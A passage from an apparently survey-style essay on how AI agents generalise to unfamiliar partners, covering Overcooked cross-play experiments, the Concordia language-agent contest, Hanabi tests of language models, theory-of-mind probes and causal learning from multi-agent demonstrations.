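In Overcooked, another common test, two cooks share a kitchen and prepare and deliver dishes, with no information hidden from either. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, suspected that many failures with new partners came mainly from unfamiliar situations rather than from poor cooperation. A partner who moves slightly differently leaves plates and onions in places where the agent may never have seen them.

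Researchers trained ten agents for each of five layouts in ordinary self-play. They then trained new agents that began each game from situations collected in matches between separately trained agents. Each of the new agents still practised only with its own partner.

| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap | Gap with varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
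| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations largely explain the gap. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, but in Coordination Ring more than half of the gap remains, though the cross-play score rose from 96 to 198.

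They also illustrate the point with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She presses one of several buttons, each of which lights one of two numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd number means one animal and an even number the other, so Bob can always work out the answer. But agents that train together get used to one button, and Bob fails when a new Alice presses another. If Bob trains with an Alice who presses buttons at random, he succeeds with any Alice.

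Like the CoinRun agents, Bob only needed more varied training. But training with random partners would not solve the lever game. If an agent's partner pulls all ten levers equally often, the agent earns 0.1 on average from any of the nine levers that pay 1 and 0.09 from the one that pays 0.9, so it would still choose one of the nine.

Training in varied kitchens can help more than training with varied partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes agents that trained in self-play across a family of about 10¹⁷ layouts. They did better than agents trained with a population of different partners, both in cross-play and when cooking with people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) later combined both kinds of variety and also tested its agent with people.

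People can quickly find the weaknesses of less varied training. Gessler and colleagues tried a public demonstration with several kinds of agent, including some trained with a model of human play. When the researchers put plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

To test cooperation more directly, Gessler and colleagues built kitchens in which cooks have hidden information and must understand each other's signals. Varied starting situations were not enough in these kitchens. Other-play could improve scores, but every method struggled with many of them, especially where the cooks had to agree on signals during the game.

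### Partners with mixed motives

Outside such games, people's interests usually overlap only in part. Melting Pot tests how reinforcement-learning agents behave in simulations of these mixed-motive social situations with co-players they have not met. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concordia contest, which applies the same idea to language models.

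In the 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or co-players. The agents had to haggle over prices, choose a pub with friends, decide whether to join a strike, form an alliance between villages and play games of trust on a reality show. In some scenarios, copies of a submitted agent made up most of the group and had to withstand a minority with a different strategy. In others, a single agent joined a group with established habits and had to adapt. All teams used the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and wrote their own code to give it memory, rules and plans.

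The agents averaged 0.43 in the 14 final scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline that Smith and colleagues call the rational agent. When a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each requirement lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants also reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so their agents may have fitted those scenarios too closely.

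These results show that the agents generalised poorly, but not why. The agents may have had too little causal knowledge or too little general ability. The model was small and sometimes failed to produce meaningful answers, so its difficulties are little evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

CICERO, a 2022 system, achieved a stronger result in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray each other. According to *Agentic World Modeling*, it scored more than twice the human average. Its designers supplemented what its language model had learned from text with a planner that explicitly modelled what players believed about each other's beliefs.

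### What does the other player know?

Psychologists often test whether a child understands other people's beliefs by telling the child a story in which one person puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and another person then moves it. To predict where the first person will look for the object, the child has to separate what that person believes from what is true.

Early language models could answer some questions of this kind, but small changes to the story led them to wrong answers. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". When he made the bag transparent, the model still answered that a person looking at it would believe it held chocolate. It had probably learned the usual form of the test without connecting belief to what the person could see.

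More recent models do better, at least on the ordinary version. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models in the Olmo2 family were more accurate on false-belief stories. It also includes questions about the character who moved the object and therefore knows where it is, which a model would get wrong if it had only learned to name the original location.

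Hanabi is a harder test because players must use what they know about each other's beliefs. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five. The best averaged 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for the best specialised programs.

The prompts normally listed what each player already knew about their own cards. Without this list, the models gave redundant hints. In another version, the models had to track what everyone knew by keeping their own notes from turn to turn. The strongest models could do this, but not reliably.

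Most models that reason at length before answering did better when they were given the possible colours and ranks of each card, along with advice on strategy and probabilities. All but one of the other models scored lower with this help. So the facts about other players' knowledge were not enough for the weaker models, which also had to work out what followed from those facts.

*Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) and *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) both argue for treating other minds as a separate modelling problem. The first proposes a "mental world model" framework for representing mental states and simulating how they change. The second reviews the field for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. It cites a paper reporting that language models perform at an adult level on questions about beliefs about beliefs, as well as benchmarks designed to expose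 weaknesses in conversation. Testing whether a separate model of this kind helps an agent deal with partners who change their behaviour during an interaction would be a better way to judge whether it is needed than relying on story questions alone, which won't settle the issue.

### What human records can teach

Defenders of learning from data can say that people have already written down many of their conventions and intentions. Choices in real life usually have names, unlike the levers. As Hu and colleagues note, two people who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet because they share ideas about the city. A language model trained on text about New York has access to the same ideas.

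The Hanabi results support this to some extent. Ramesh and colleagues found that teams mixing two language models scored between what each model scored with copies of itself. By contrast, the scores of specialised agents can collapse completely in cross-play. The difference is probably because the language models learned from much of the same human writing.

Telling a model about a convention can also replace practice. In the tests with human-like partners, the language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.43 points in two-player games, and 9.91 after Dizdarević and colleagues described the conventions that players on the platform use. The higher score is still poor, and the same description hardly helped in three-player games, where the average rose from 14.38 to 14.62. Each average comes from only 100 games.

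Training on recorded games can help more. Ramesh and colleagues improved a small model's Hanabi score by up to 156 per cent by training it on games played by language models and on ratings of possible moves. The version trained by reinforcement learning on those ratings did 11 percentage points better on a cooperative guessing game, so what it learned wasn't limited to Hanabi.

*Agentic World Modeling* describes experiments in which language models received demographic profiles and answered survey questions as people with those profiles might. Their answers closely matched those in American election surveys. But a model that predicts how voters answer today may not predict how they would respond to a candidate who changed position because of the survey.

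### Why causal knowledge could make learning from others cheaper

Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that causal thinking suits creatures who live among other agents. A complete physical account of a broken vase would involve countless molecules and cracks, but people can say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. That explanation is short enough to pass on and tells the listener what to prevent. They write that causal thinking also supports learning from demonstrations, working out other people's intentions, and assigning credit and blame.

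Knowing why someone acts also makes a demonstration more informative. A person who watches a cook hum while kneading dough knows that only the kneading matters for the bread. A learner without this knowledge might have to watch many cooks, or try making bread in silence, to find out. Similarly, an agent that understands why a Hanabi partner gives a hint may be able to interpret hints it has never seen.

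This is a good reason to expect a learner with causal knowledge to need fewer examples of a new task. But designers may not have to supply that knowledge, since a language model might learn a good deal about intentions from human writing.

### Learning causes by watching a group

Demonstrations by several agents have the same problem as the recordings of the driver with the brake light. Ghosh (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, gives the example of an autonomous car that learns to accelerate when the car beside it does, although both drivers were responding to a green light. Ghosh treats such shared intentions as a hidden common cause, and proves that under certain assumptions one can still work out the effect of one agent's action:

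P(next state | do(a), history) = the sum over b of P(next state | a, b, history) × P(b | history)

Here a is the agent's own action and b stands for the actions of all the others.

Suppose two workers can move a heavy cupboard only if both push. They privately agree when to push, and do so half the time. In the records, the cupboard moves every time worker A pushes. If we make A push regardless of the agreement, B still pushes only half the time, so the cupboard moves only half the time. The records include no cases of A pushing alone, so a learner can't know from them that the cupboard wouldn't move.

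To remedy this, Ghosh makes each agent act at random with probability σ while it gives demonstrations. A then sometimes pushes alone, and the cupboard doesn't move. In three simulated tasks, models trained on demonstrations with more randomness predicted much better when the agents switched to an adversarial policy. In a navigation task, the error fell by up to two orders of magnitude.

Models with more accurate causal graphs also made better predictions under the new policies, but apparently not because of the graphs. Across 1,240 trained models, the relationship disappeared when Ghosh compared models trained with the same amount of randomness, and a model without a graph did as well on the same data. However, a graph roughly halved the error when the agents saw only part of a stretched version of one environment. Models with a wrong graph did worse than models with no graph.

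Random actions can also disrupt the cooperation that the model is supposed to observe, such as when two agents must let each other pass in a narrow corridor. They didn't prepare the models for rearranged rooms either. The error in a rearranged room was typically 1.9 times the error in the original room when training included almost no randomness, and 5.3 times when training was almost completely random.

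Ghosh's method is meant to separate the physics of the environment from the agents' intentions, and its formula takes the other agents' behaviour from the records. If B notices that A has started pushing at odd times and decides to help, or to give up and leave, the recorded 50 per cent no longer applies. The learner would know how the cupboard moves but not what B will do next. This is the goalkeeper problem again, and random actions in old demonstrations don't solve it.

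The theorem also gives conditions under which a learner can work out the effects of actions, but it doesn't show that a successful agent must know them. Ceriscioli and Mohan's theorem does concern what can be recovered from a robust agent, but it assumes the other agents have fixed policies. There seems to be no theorem yet showing that an agent needs a causal model of partners who respond strategically. Any such theorem would have to exclude cases like the penalty kick, where the kicker can guarantee a good result by tossing a coin, without knowing how the goalkeeper thinks.
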